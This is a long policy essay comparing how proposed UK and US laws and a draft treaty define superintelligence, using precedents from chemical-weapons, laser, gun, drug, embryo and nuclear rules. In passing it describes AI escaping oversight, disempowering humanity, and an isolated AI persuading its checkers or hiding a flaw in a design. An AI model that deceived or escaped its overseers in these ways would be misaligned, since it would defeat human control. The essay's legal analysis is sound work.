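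## Defining superintelligence by the harm it could do

A drafter concerned mainly with harm can define superintelligence by the harm it could do instead of listing its abilities. ControlAI, Scher and colleagues, and Sanders and Casar all do this at least in part.

Two other texts define superintelligence partly by harm. Alex Sobel, working with ControlAI, proposed a "kill switch" amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the proposal could be the first law to define superintelligence. US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) almost a year before the Sanders-Casar bill.

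| Text | What the AI could do | Purpose of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's draft bill, clause 3 | Seriously damage British security by defeating or getting round the authorities | Criminal ban |
| Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, Article II | Plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Treaty ban, enforced through numerical limits |
| Sanders and Casar's summary, second part | Plan and execute "the disempowerment of humanity" | Criminal ban |
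| ControlAI's kill switch amendment | "Autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability" | Emergency shutdown power |
| S. 2938 | Modify itself in ways that could escape human control, while also matching people at most tasks | Federal testing programme |

These harms differ greatly in size. An AI that could destroy humanity could presumably overthrow a government, but a far less capable AI might be able to do that too. A ban based on the smaller harm therefore takes effect earlier. Scher and colleagues can use the largest harm because their limits on training are meant to stop developers long before they build an AI capable of it.

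It is unclear how much harm the American bill requires. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September adds that an AI could disempower humanity "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". If this is only one way of disempowering humanity, a prosecutor must still show that people everywhere would lose power. If undermining the government is enough, a program that could run an effective propaganda campaign against Congress might meet the definition.

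Reports on the bill unveiled on 23 September don't mention the US government in this part of the definition. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) refers to the "destruction or disempowerment of humanity", as does Stan. Adding "destruction" changes little, because destroying humanity would also disempower it. Roll Call mentions only destruction. A definition limited to that would exempt an AI that took every important decision away from people but left them alive.

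The kill switch amendment requires all three of its conditions to be met, so it would not cover an AI that compromised national security under the direction of a foreign spy, because the AI would not be acting autonomously. The phrase "upend international stability" is very vague, but this matters less than it would in a criminal law, because the amendment would allow a minister to shut down data centres, not a court to imprison anyone.

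### A definition that uses both comparison and harm

The definition in S. 2938 is both comparative and harm-based. It covers any AI that has three characteristics or could easily be modified to have them. The AI must be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives. It must match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks". It must also have the potential to change or improve itself so that it "could plausibly circumvent" human control, which would pose a serious new kind of danger to humanity.

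Much of this would be too speculative for a criminal trial, but Hawley and Blumenthal's bill does not ban superintelligence. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for AI that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The programme would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and would propose responses, possibly including nationalisation. Developers who refused to take part would face fines of at least $1 million a day, whether or not their systems were superintelligent.

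The bill's separate definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" would be even less suitable for a ban. It covers any AI that behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that replied in English when the user had asked for French would qualify.

Sanders and Casar's summary shares much of its wording with S. 2938, including "match or exceed" and the phrase about easy modification. But it puts "or" between the comparison with humans and the harm, so meeting either condition is enough, which makes the definition much wider. An AI that matches people at most tasks but couldn't threaten anyone is a superintelligence under the summary but not under S. 2938.

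### Clause 3, word by word

ControlAI's draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom". It must be able to do so "because of its capabilities to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" relevant human authorities, meaning the armed forces, the UK Government, the intelligence services and the police.

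The draft's definition of superintelligence does not require a system to surpass humans or master any task. The only mental ability it requires comes from the definition of an AI system, which must be able to adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance, as a spam filter that learns from its mistakes can.

The phrase "can cause" covers damage that has not happened, even if it is unlikely. But what an AI can do depends on its circumstances, and a court would have to decide which ones to assume. The court could consider only the passwords and network connections the AI has now, or any that someone might give it.

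The court would also have to decide how much human help to allow for. When ControlAI defines dangerous precursor skills, such as hacking, it requires the AI to be able to use them "independently", but Clause 3 does not contain that word. If the court took the omission to be deliberate, an AI that could do serious damage only when expert foreign hackers used it would count as a superintelligence.

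Clause 3 does not define "serious damage" in deaths, pounds or days of disruption. British law already uses the phrase. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, as amended, hacking that causes, or creates a significant risk of, serious damage to national security carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. But a jury in such a case can look at what the hacker did, whereas under clause 3 it might have to assess an attack that nobody has attempted.

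The words **"because of its capabilities"** could exclude some catastrophes. Suppose an AI could design a virus that would kill a million people in Britain while ministers, soldiers and police officers carried on with their work. The defence could argue that the damage would come from the virus, not from an ability to defeat the authorities. The prosecution would reply that anyone releasing the virus would first have to get past the police. ControlAI deals with biological weapons more directly in its list of precursor skills.

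The five verbs vary in strength. "Neutralise" suggests defeating an army, but even an encrypted phone can help someone "circumvent" the police. Only the requirement of serious damage excludes such ordinary tools from the definition. "Displace" does not require hostility, so it could cover an AI that ministers had willingly allowed to make their decisions.

The list of **"relevant human authorities"** is exhaustive, and it leaves out Parliament, the courts, the Bank of England and the Scottish and Welsh governments. Prosecutors could sometimes get round the omission. For example, an AI that could blackmail enough MPs could bring down the UK Government, which is on the list.

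It is also unclear whether the AI must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. The defence would point out that "authorities" is plural and that the list ends with "and". But under the Interpretation Act 1978, plural words in a statute normally include the singular. An AI that could make a single police force ineffective might therefore meet the definition, if that could lead to serious damage to national security.

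### Two hard cases

A hypothetical program can only break into computer networks, but it could disable the British government's communications for a month. If it adapts to the networks it attacks, it would be a superintelligence under ControlAI's definition. It would not meet S. 2938's test because it does not match people at most tasks. It might fall under Sanders and Casar's summary if it worked equally well against the US government, but disabling a government for a month would not disempower humanity.

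ControlAI could reasonably accept this result, since a program that dangerous may deserve a ban whatever people call it. But governments build cyberweapons too, and the ban in ControlAI's draft binds the Crown, meaning the British state. A tool that could break into a foreign ministry's network might also work on a similar network in London. The draft also rules out the defence that the accused intended the work to be beneficial. British officials who deliberately built such a program to test the country's defences could therefore face prosecution.

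Suppose an AI is better than every living scientist at every kind of research, but it runs on a computer with no network connection and can only print answers, which three people check before anyone uses them. It meets the Statement's comparison with humans, but as installed it can't do much damage to Britain. With an internet connection, it might be able to. Even without one, it might persuade the three people to help it, or give them a design with a hidden flaw that they miss.

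S. 2938 could cover this AI if it met the other conditions, because connecting it to a network is an easy modification. Sanders and Casar require the ability to "plan and execute", so an AI that could only plan would meet their comparison with humans but not the harm part of their definition. Clause 3 does not mention modification, so the developer could argue that isolation makes the AI legal. Isolation does make the AI safer, but anyone who copied its weights to a connected computer could remove that protection in a few hours.

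### When a country's defences improve

Whether an AI can cause serious damage depends partly on how well the authorities can resist it. An AI could therefore start or stop counting as a superintelligence under clause 3 without changing.

Suppose a court decides that serious damage means breaking into at least 10 of the 20 most important government networks. In March, an AI can break into 14 of them, so it counts as a superintelligence. By June, engineers have fixed many of the flaws, and the same AI can break into only six, so it is legal. A more capable model released in July can break into nine, so it is legal too. If the government later neglects its defences, both models could become illegal.

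It makes some sense for a country with better defences to permit more, because an AI that the authorities can reliably stop does not pose the danger that justifies the ban. But developers would find it hard to know what was legal, because governments keep the weaknesses in their defences secret. A company running a lawful AI system could start breaking the law on the day a government department switched off a firewall, unless the court required proof that the company knew. ControlAI treats each day of a continuing offence as a separate offence.

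Secrecy would cause problems for prosecutors as well. To prove that an AI could break into 14 networks, they might have to reveal how. In an English criminal trial, a judge can let the prosecution withhold sensitive material. But if withholding it would make the trial unfair, the prosecution must disclose it or drop the case.

A developer starting a year-long project would also have to predict how strong Britain's defences would be by the end. The developer's own work could strengthen those defences, since an AI that is good at finding flaws can help engineers fix them.

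The threshold would also vary between countries, although one purpose of ControlAI's draft is to advance an international ban. If every country adopted clause 3 with its own name in place of the United Kingdom's, the same AI could count as a superintelligence in Iceland but not in Germany. A definition based on harm to humanity avoids this problem, but whether an AI meets it still depends on defences. Better vaccines, for example, would make some plans to destroy humanity less likely to work.

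A drafter could stop the threshold from moving by tying it to the defences that existed on a fixed date. A regulator could keep a copy of the government's networks from that date and test every new AI against it. But after a few years, even a mediocre hacking program might defeat those defences, and the law would then ban systems that no longer threatened anyone. Tests on the copy also wouldn't measure how well ministers or soldiers could resist manipulation.

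### A lawyer's case against outcome definitions

A lawyer argued in 2025 that a ban cannot work if it defines the banned AI by its outcome. The argument appears in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk. It is aimed at definitions such as "whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction", and has four steps:

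1. A ban has to take effect before the harm happens.
2. If the law defines the banned AI only by its ultimate outcome, nobody can apply the law until that outcome has happened.
3. If the outcome is human extinction, nobody will be left to apply the law.
4. The law should therefore ban measurable features that make the outcome possible, such as the ability to copy itself or acquire resources, and hold developers liable whatever they intended.

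The lawyer points out that other laws already work this way. European data protection law allows fines for inadequate security even if nobody has stolen any data, and American export law penalises people who supply restricted software without a licence, whatever their intent. The lawyer also thinks vague definitions are more dangerous here than in ordinary criminal law, because society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder trial. Companies could look for loopholes in a vague AI ban, as they do with tax law, and legally achieve perhaps 80% of what it was meant to prevent.

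The second step does not apply to definitions based on what an AI could do. A court can apply the words "can cause" before any damage occurs, just as it can convict someone of dangerous driving when nobody was hurt. ControlAI's draft goes further and would punish reckless work on a superintelligence before anyone has finished building it.

Evidence is still a problem, because before the harm happens a court can only rely on predictions, and competent experts may disagree about them. The lawyer's alternative makes proof easier, since an expert can show that an AI copied itself to another computer but cannot safely demonstrate that it could overthrow a government.

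Commenters raised several objections to the post. One doubted that most proposed bans rely on outcomes, since many limit chips or training compute. The lawyer conceded that the original claim was probably too broad and said it was about the arguments campaigners often make.

Another reader argued that a campaign slogan does not need the precision of a statute. The American ban on assault weapons had a simple name, but the law listed particular models and features and restricted magazines holding more than ten rounds. The lawyer agreed that campaigns can be less precise, but wanted campaigners to have specific proposals ready when legislators asked for them.

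The assault weapons ban is also an argument against the lawyer's solution. The ban was meant to reduce gun deaths, but one commenter argued that many of its restrictions were largely about appearance, while more powerful hunting rifles remained legal. If that is right, a precise rule can be easy to enforce and still miss much of the danger. The commenter preferred to list forbidden activities and also ban any other way of building a superintelligence. The lawyer expected this approach to fail because company lawyers would look for ways around whatever wording governments had agreed on.

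A reader working in Tokyo offered the example of Japan's tax authority, which publishes guidance but can still penalise a company that follows the letter of the law while violating its spirit. An AI regulator could use similar discretion when granting licences or suspending a project. A criminal court has much less discretion because people must have fair notice of what is illegal. The lawyer worried that AI companies would move their most dangerous work abroad. The reader replied that every global treaty has to deal with that problem.

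Other commenters wanted to begin with a broad ban and narrow it as scientists learned more, because a perfect definition could take too long to develop. One suggested treating every AI as an AGI unless it was verifiably incapable of being one. Another replied that a similar definition of a nuclear weapon would include a glass of tap water. A broad initial ban would be easier to defend if developers only had to apply for permission than if they faced life imprisonment.

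### The case for harm-based wording

The best argument for defining superintelligence by harm is that the ban is meant to prevent harm. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes the ban's purpose as stopping companies from "building machines humans cannot control". Scher and colleagues are most worried about AIs that become capable enough to disempower humanity permanently. They think this could lead to extinction, either because the AIs intend it or as a side effect of their pursuing other goals. A definition based on capability covers both cases because it does not depend on the AI's intent.

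Harm-based wording also gives developers better incentives. Under some comparative definitions, a company can keep a dangerous AI legal by leaving it bad at judging music. If the definition depends on the ability to defeat the authorities, the company has to make the AI less able to defeat them, which is the purpose of the law. The company could still cheat by hiding what the AI can do.

A harm-based definition would leave legal an AI that is far better than any human at mathematics but can't threaten anyone. The drafter would not need to choose which humans to compare AI with or decide how many tasks count as "essentially all". But courts would have to rely on predictions about attacks, which are much harder to check than answers to mathematics problems.

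Clause 3 could be much more precise and still focus on harm. A drafter could specify what access and human help to assume the AI has, and which date's defences to assume it faces. The drafter could also give examples of serious damage, such as the government losing command of the armed forces for a day. Experts could still disagree about whether an AI was capable of causing such damage, but they would be assessing the same scenario.

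## How earlier laws defined the things they banned

Anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence can borrow from earlier bans on chemical weapons, blinding lasers, assault weapons, designer drugs, embryo research and nuclear weapons, each of which defines the forbidden thing differently. In most of these cases, experts could examine the banned item or already understood the physics or chemistry behind it, but they have no superintelligence to examine and do not yet understand the science behind it.

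### By purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its intended use. Chlorine, for example, can kill people but also purifies drinking water, so the treaty could not simply ban it. Under Article II, every toxic chemical is a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

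Owners can lie about their intentions, so the treaty also requires the types and quantities of chemicals to be consistent with the stated purpose. A laboratory that tests gas masks can justify keeping a gram of nerve agent, but not ten tonnes.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their intended use, which works well for new inventions. The treaty includes lists of chemicals, but inspectors use them only to decide what to monitor. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that an unlisted chemical is still a weapon if someone intends it as one. The treaty covered the Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in Salisbury in 2018, even though it was not on the lists.

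The exemption for law enforcement has caused more trouble. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hostages, and more than 120 of the hostages died. Member states took until 2021 to decide that law enforcement does not include spraying such chemicals into the air.

A similar ban on superintelligence would prohibit AI above some level of ability unless the developer intended it for medicine, science or another approved use. Every AI company would claim such a purpose, and many would be sincere. Their sincerity doesn't help if the danger is that people with good intentions lose control of what they build. ControlAI's draft therefore rules out good intentions as a defence.

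The check on quantities is more useful. If a company says it is training a program to read X-rays but uses as much computing power as a leading general-purpose model, an inspector should ask why. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors the information to do this by requiring countries to report the code, the data and the expected amount of computing before any training run above 10²² FLOP. Their technical body could also permit unusually large runs for specific purposes, such as self-driving vehicles.

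### By design

The closest precedent in timing for a ban on superintelligence is the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), which prohibits the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes it as the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had yet used in battle. That description may be wrong, because a 1997 CIA document attributes more than 4,000 eye injuries among Iranian soldiers in the 1980s to Iraqi lasers and concludes that Iraq used some of the lasers to injure people.

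Armies wanted to keep the lasers they used to measure distances and mark targets, which can blind people by accident. Banning only lasers "specifically designed" to blind let them do so, but the negotiators disagreed about what "specifically" meant. The American delegation thought it covered any laser with blinding as one of its functions. The French took it to mean "exclusively", which would have made a blinding weapon legal as soon as its maker added a second use. According to Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Red Cross persuaded delegates to write the American meaning into the text, which now covers lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

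Ten states wanted the protocol to ban production as well, but four objected that this would require inspections, so a country can still legally build and store the weapons. The protocol also exempts accidental blinding by lasers aimed at optical equipment. Doswald-Beck points out that a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person holding them and does not damage the binoculars. She argues that the exemption cannot excuse this, because the blinding is deliberate.

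The delegates also had trouble defining blindness. They chose a score of less than 20/200 on the standard eye chart, which means seeing less at 20 feet than a person with normal sight sees at 200. An eye specialist had told them that this scale measures blurred vision, like that caused by cataracts, whereas lasers destroy parts of the retina. They kept the number, alongside a description in words, because it was the only internationally recognised measure. Legislators could easily make the same mistake by choosing an AI benchmark because it is famous, even if it doesn't measure what they want to prohibit.

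Despite its gaps, the protocol seems to have worked. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports that the United States had opposed any such ban only nine months earlier. In October 1995 the US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people a kilometre away, even though its official targets were optical sights and the exemption might have covered it. The Chinese company Norinco also appears to have withdrawn a laser it had advertised as able to injure enemy soldiers' eyes, and both decisions went further than the protocol's wording required.

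ControlAI's draft uses the same technique when it prohibits "activities designed to develop" a superintelligence. But an engineer who builds a laser chooses its power and wavelength, and can calculate what it will do to an eye at a given distance. An AI developer chooses the data and the training method, but Scher and colleagues write that nobody can confidently predict a new AI's abilities before training it. A company could honestly say that it had set out to design an office assistant and ended up with something far more capable. ControlAI's offence of recklessness is meant for such cases. The laser protocol has no equivalent, and Scher and colleagues consider the protocol too weak a model because a similar ban would not stop anyone from testing a superintelligence or creating one by accident.

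### By listed features

If nobody can say what a machine was designed for, a law can list features that an inspector can see. Besides naming particular guns, the American assault weapons ban of 1994 set a general test. A semi-automatic rifle with a detachable magazine was illegal if it had at least two of these five features:

- a folding or telescoping stock
- a pistol grip that protrudes conspicuously
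- a bayonet mount
- a flash suppressor, or a threaded barrel to which the owner could attach one
- a grenade launcher

A police officer holding the rifle could apply this test in a minute. Manufacturers could also apply it, and they removed features until only one was left. Colt and its competitors sold versions of the AR-15 rifle that kept the pistol grip but had no bayonet mount or flash suppressor, and these fired the same ammunition just as fast as the banned versions. Intratec replaced its TEC-9 pistol, which the law banned by name, with a slightly altered model called the AB-10, whose letters reportedly stood for "after ban". Guns and large magazines from before the ban also stayed legal, and Congress let the law expire in 2004.

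A comparable AI law might ban any system with three of the following: long-term memory, the ability to copy itself, the ability to change its own weights, and the ability to work unattended for a week. These features have more to do with danger than a bayonet mount does, so removing one might make the system safer. But a developer could restore a missing software feature for millions of users overnight. An inspector also can't identify an AI's abilities by looking at it, and the developer may not know about all of them.

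A redesign could involve much more than removing a feature. Scher and colleagues worry that a treaty covering only machine learning would encourage researchers to invent kinds of AI it did not cover. They therefore define AI very broadly, but admit that their definition may be too broad because it might include spellcheckers.

### By similarity

Drug dealers have evaded bans in the same way as the gun makers. Once a government lists a drug as illegal, a chemist can alter the molecule slightly and sell a new substance with much the same effect. In 1986 Congress responded with a law on "analogues", which treats a substance intended for human consumption like an illegal drug if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" and it has, or the seller claims it has, a similar or stronger effect on the nervous system.

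Stephen McFadden supplied a video shop in Virginia with white powders known as "bath salts", comparing them to cocaine and crystal meth. Some packets were labelled "not for human consumption". At his trial, he argued that he hadn't known the law covered the powders. The judge told the jury, in effect, that he need only have known he was selling a substance with drug-like effects and meant people to consume it, and the jury convicted him. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015, reproduced by FindLaw), the Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Prosecutors must prove either that the seller knew the substance was legally controlled, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue of a controlled drug.

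McFadden also argued that the law would be too vague unless the Court adopted his reading of it. The Court disagreed, partly for a reason it had already given in *Hoffman Estates*, that a requirement of knowledge reduces vagueness. Chief Justice John Roberts agreed with the result but doubted that knowing a drug's name is always enough. To make the point, he asked readers which of two cough medicines, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, was a controlled substance. (It is hydrocodone.)

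"Substantially similar" is still hard to apply. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado refused to apply the law to a stimulant called AET because chemists could not agree on whether its structure was similar enough to that of a banned drug. The chemists disagreed even though they knew the exact structure of the molecule, so experts will probably disagree more about whether neural networks are similar.

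A law that banned superintelligence by similarity would need an existing superintelligence to compare other systems with. When Congress banned drugs this way, it could refer to a long list of drugs whose effects doctors had already seen. An AI regulator could start with less capable systems, by listing particular models that it had found too dangerous and extending the ban to any model with substantially similar abilities. This would catch a company that renamed a banned model or retrained it slightly. Comparing structures would be much less useful. Molecules with similar structures often have similar effects, but two networks with identical structures can have completely different abilities if their developers trained them on different data.

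### By a numerical limit

In the 1980s a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Hansard (2026) records that Lord Hunt of Kings Heath cited this limit on 29 January, when he asked the government about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Repeating a comparison Baroness Harding had made three days earlier, he said that embryos could survive for only two days in a laboratory at the time of the proposal, so Warnock had settled the moral question before the technology existed. Researchers had in fact grown embryos for about five days by 1971, but 14 days was still far beyond normal practice.

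The UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 forbids keeping an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak, a faint line of cells that is the first sign of the body's layout. The Act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days, even if it isn't visible under a microscope. The streak provides a reason for the limit, which is easy to enforce because it is set in days. The limit restricted few scientists until 2016, when two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and then ended their experiments because of the rule.

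The 14-day limit in Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 has been less of a problem than the word "embryo". The Act originally referred to an embryo "where fertilisation is complete", but cloning produces embryos without fertilisation. In 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the Act covered cloned embryos anyway, because Parliament could not have meant to leave them unregulated. Scientists have since grown structures from stem cells that closely resemble 14-day embryos. These don't come from an egg and a sperm, and they have no obvious first day to count from. The British fertility regulator has treated them as outside the Act.

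The obvious AI equivalent of the 14-day limit on embryo research is a limit on training compute, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft. They point out that treaties often use numbers to avoid arguments about words. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons of more than 150 kilotons underground. Embryos develop on a schedule that biologists know well, so 14 days marks about the same stage in each of them. But the ability a developer can get from 10²⁴ FLOP grows as training methods improve, and researchers know of no event in training that, like the primitive streak in an embryo, would mark where to stop.

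Warnock's limit was also easy to accept because it stopped almost no existing work. By contrast, between 50 and 100 AI models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues. Countries have sometimes agreed to limits below what they already had, as when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the major naval powers to scrap dozens of warships. But that took a difficult negotiation between governments, and Hunt's comparison understates how hard it would now be to set an early limit.

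### By leaving the word undefined

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contains almost no definitions. Under Article II, as quoted in PAX's *Making Nuclear Weapons* (2017), countries without nuclear weapons promise "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. The treaty does not define "nuclear weapon", and the blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) notes that it does not define "manufacture" either. It does specify which countries may have nuclear weapons, namely those that had built and exploded one before 1 January 1967.

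The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left open how close to a bomb a country could get. William Foster, who had led the American negotiators, told the Senate in 1968 that building a prototype would count as manufacture, as would making parts that were useful only in a nuclear explosive. Enriching uranium for a peaceful programme would not count if inspectors could monitor it. These distinctions are not in the treaty, and governments have argued for decades about whether countries such as Iran were enriching uranium for peaceful reasons. Lawyers also disagree about fuel for nuclear-powered submarines, which is not a weapon but may not count as a peaceful use.

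The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has still been fairly successful, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. Inspectors don't usually need to decide what "manufacture" means because they monitor the materials. Every nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one. Each country has a separate agreement with the agency that sets out the details of its inspections.

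Legislators could similarly leave "superintelligence" undefined and control AI chips. Diplomats might accept this in a treaty, since governments can negotiate over unclear cases, but a criminal law written this way would not give people fair notice of what it bans. In 1968 "nuclear weapon" hardly needed explaining, because two had destroyed cities, and governments had tested hundreds more. There is no comparable example of a superintelligence to make the term clear.

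Controlling chips is also less certain to work than controlling plutonium. Physics sets the minimum amount of material for a bomb, but nobody knows how many chips a superintelligence would need. Scher and colleagues accept that if someone invents a kind of AI that needs far fewer chips, their agreement would probably have to change and could become much harder to enforce.

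## Whether the ban applies to a model, a system or a group of agents

A ban also has to specify whether an inspector should assess a model, the system built around it, or a group of AI agents working together, because the same weights can be harmless in one arrangement and dangerous in another.

### Models

A model is easy to identify. Its weights are a computer file, so an inspector can check whether two companies have identical copies, and a court can order the file destroyed. ControlAI's draft would extend destruction orders to partly trained models and to every copy, backup and derivative. A rule about models can also apply before anyone connects the model to anything.

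Developers can add abilities without changing the weights. Replacing the standard software raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%. If a law set the limit at 90%, inspectors using the standard software would approve the model, and any customer could then exceed the limit by installing better software. Tools and longer running time have similar effects. A model that plays chess badly can beat a grandmaster if it can run a chess program, and an agent that works for a week can finish projects that it couldn't finish in an hour.

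Even a test of the model alone is a test of a small system, because weights do nothing until software runs them. The law would have to specify which software to use. If inspectors use only the developer's software, they will miss abilities that other software adds. If they use the best software available, a developer could break the law because of a program it had never heard of.

### Where a system ends

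A rule about systems covers the memory, tools and permissions as well as the model, but it has to define where the system ends. A small firm's agent might use a model on another company's servers, a third company's search engine and a fourth company's chess program. If the search engine and chess program count as part of the system, it is superhuman at chess and can look up almost any published fact. If they don't count, an inspector would be testing little more than the model.

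Weitzel (2025) argues in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* that neither hardware nor software provides an adequate boundary, partly because a single application can consist of several programs with different owners.

A drafter could count every tool that the agent can use without further permission from a person. The chess program would then count towards the agent's abilities, but the chess company need not be liable, because the drafter can decide separately what a test includes and who can be prosecuted.

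The definition of an AI system matters too, and legislators have often written bad ones. Weitzel examined 100 definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used wording that would treat a sundial as AI, and another third had no definition. A sundial would qualify, for example, if AI meant anything that turns an input into useful information, because it turns sunlight into the time.

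ControlAI's draft avoids that mistake by covering only systems that can adapt their behaviour in ways their developers did not fully specify in advance. This excludes sundials and pocket calculators, whose makers know exactly how they will respond. It probably includes a chatbot whose weights never change, because its developers did not specify its answers. A defence lawyer might argue, however, that a system with fixed weights cannot adapt.

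The definition still covers much ordinary software, including spam filters that learn. This matters little for the ban itself, because a spam filter can't defeat the army. But the draft also requires the Home Secretary to make rules for everyone who develops AI systems, and breaking those rules without a reasonable excuse would be an offence. Spam filter makers would have some protection, because the burden of the rules must be proportionate to the risk and the Home Secretary must explain why the rules restrict no more than the threats require.

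### Abilities that someone could add later

Sanders and Casar address added abilities by covering any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden capabilities. Under this wording, a developer couldn't avoid the ban by disconnecting an agent's memory before an inspection and reconnecting it afterwards. But the wording doesn't specify who would make the change, or with what resources. A user can connect a browser in a few minutes, while retraining a model to hack might take a team of specialists a month, which would be easy for a government but not possible for most individuals.

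The phrase also appears only in the part of their definition that compares AI with humans. The part about disempowering humanity covers systems that "have sufficient capabilities" to do so. A developer could argue that a system lacking one necessary tool was legal under that part, even if someone could easily add the tool. Stan's description of the September bill does not mention modification in either part.

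A modification that is difficult when a model is released can also become easy later. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights in March, and in June a stranger releases free software that makes the model far more capable. The company's model may now be illegal, even though the company has done nothing since March. It can't recall the weights, because thousands of people have downloaded them. Those people could be breaking the law too, since Reason notes that the bill would forbid possessing a system with even one of the precursor traits, as well as developing, funding or deploying it.

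Roll Call lists a system's capacity to modify its own functions among the precursor traits. Many of today's coding agents have this trait if installing a new program counts as modifying their functions, but far fewer do if only changing their own weights counts.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats models and systems separately. Under its preamble, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The Act regulates systems mainly by their use, with strict rules for uses such as selecting job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and those with the most capable models have extra ones. The separation is not strict, because officials can consider a model's access to tools when deciding whether it belongs in the most capable group.

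The Act also transfers the original provider's duties to a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a rough threshold. A company that retrains someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the retraining takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

That test would work poorly for a ban. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a company could use up to 10²⁵ FLOP on retraining without becoming the provider. It might need only 10²³ FLOP, a three-hundredth of the original amount, to make the model much better at hacking. Adding tools or memory might take no training.

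European law mostly covers changes that somebody has already made, while Sanders and Casar's phrase covers possible ones. The American approach suits a ban better, because by the time somebody makes the modification, the superintelligence could already exist. But it also punishes developers for what strangers might do. A drafter could limit this by specifying the modifications a developer has to consider, such as anything that ten engineers could do in a month for $100,000 with software available on the release date. Anyone who made more extensive modifications would be responsible for the result.

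### A thousand copies

Inspectors who test one agent at a time could still miss a dangerous group. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together vastly outperform anything that exists today across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer. Bostrom thought any of them could eventually create the others. A ban on quality superintelligence alone would therefore leave the other two forms as indirect ways to reach it.

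Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of a model that is about as good as a competent engineer. Working day and night at human speed, the copies do 24,000 hours of work a day, which would take one engineer about 13 years. An inspector who tested any single copy would find no superhuman ability.

Running many copies of a model helps more with some tasks than with others. If each of 1,000 copies has a 0.5% chance of breaking into a network, and the copies succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one gets in is 99.3% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰). Extra copies are useful for hacking because a successful break-in is obvious, whereas with legal advice someone would still have to find the best of 1,000 answers. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so the true chance of a break-in would be lower, and if they all failed on the same problems, 1,000 copies would do no better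 than one.

Groups of different agents can avoid shared blind spots. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of which is an AGI. In their example of a financial report, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. Businesses have a reason to build such groups because a specialist agent is often good enough and costs less than the best general model. AI agents can also exchange information much faster than employees can, and one coordinator can deal with all of them directly instead of through layers of managers.

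Tomašev and colleagues would count a group of agents as a patchwork AGI if it routinely solved tasks that none of its members could solve alone, in enough different fields to count as generally intelligent. A ban on superintelligence could use the same test with a higher threshold. But they accept that there may be no clear moment when a group reaches the threshold, and without one a prosecutor would struggle to establish when the crime began. The group's skills could accumulate slowly, or improve suddenly when someone introduces better coordinating software.

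The law would also have to specify which agents belong to the group. The table compares three possible tests.

| Arrangement | Same weights? | Same operator? | Working together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company runs a thousand copies on one research project | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A company runs a thousand copies, each answering a different customer | Yes | Yes | No |
| A thousand people each run a downloaded copy at home | Yes | No | No |
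| Forty companies' different agents complete one order | No | No | Yes |

Grouping agents by their weights would combine many that have never communicated, and grouping them by operator would treat every popular chatbot service as a single huge system. Whether the agents work together is the most relevant test, but it is also the hardest to apply, because an inspector has to know what they tell each other.

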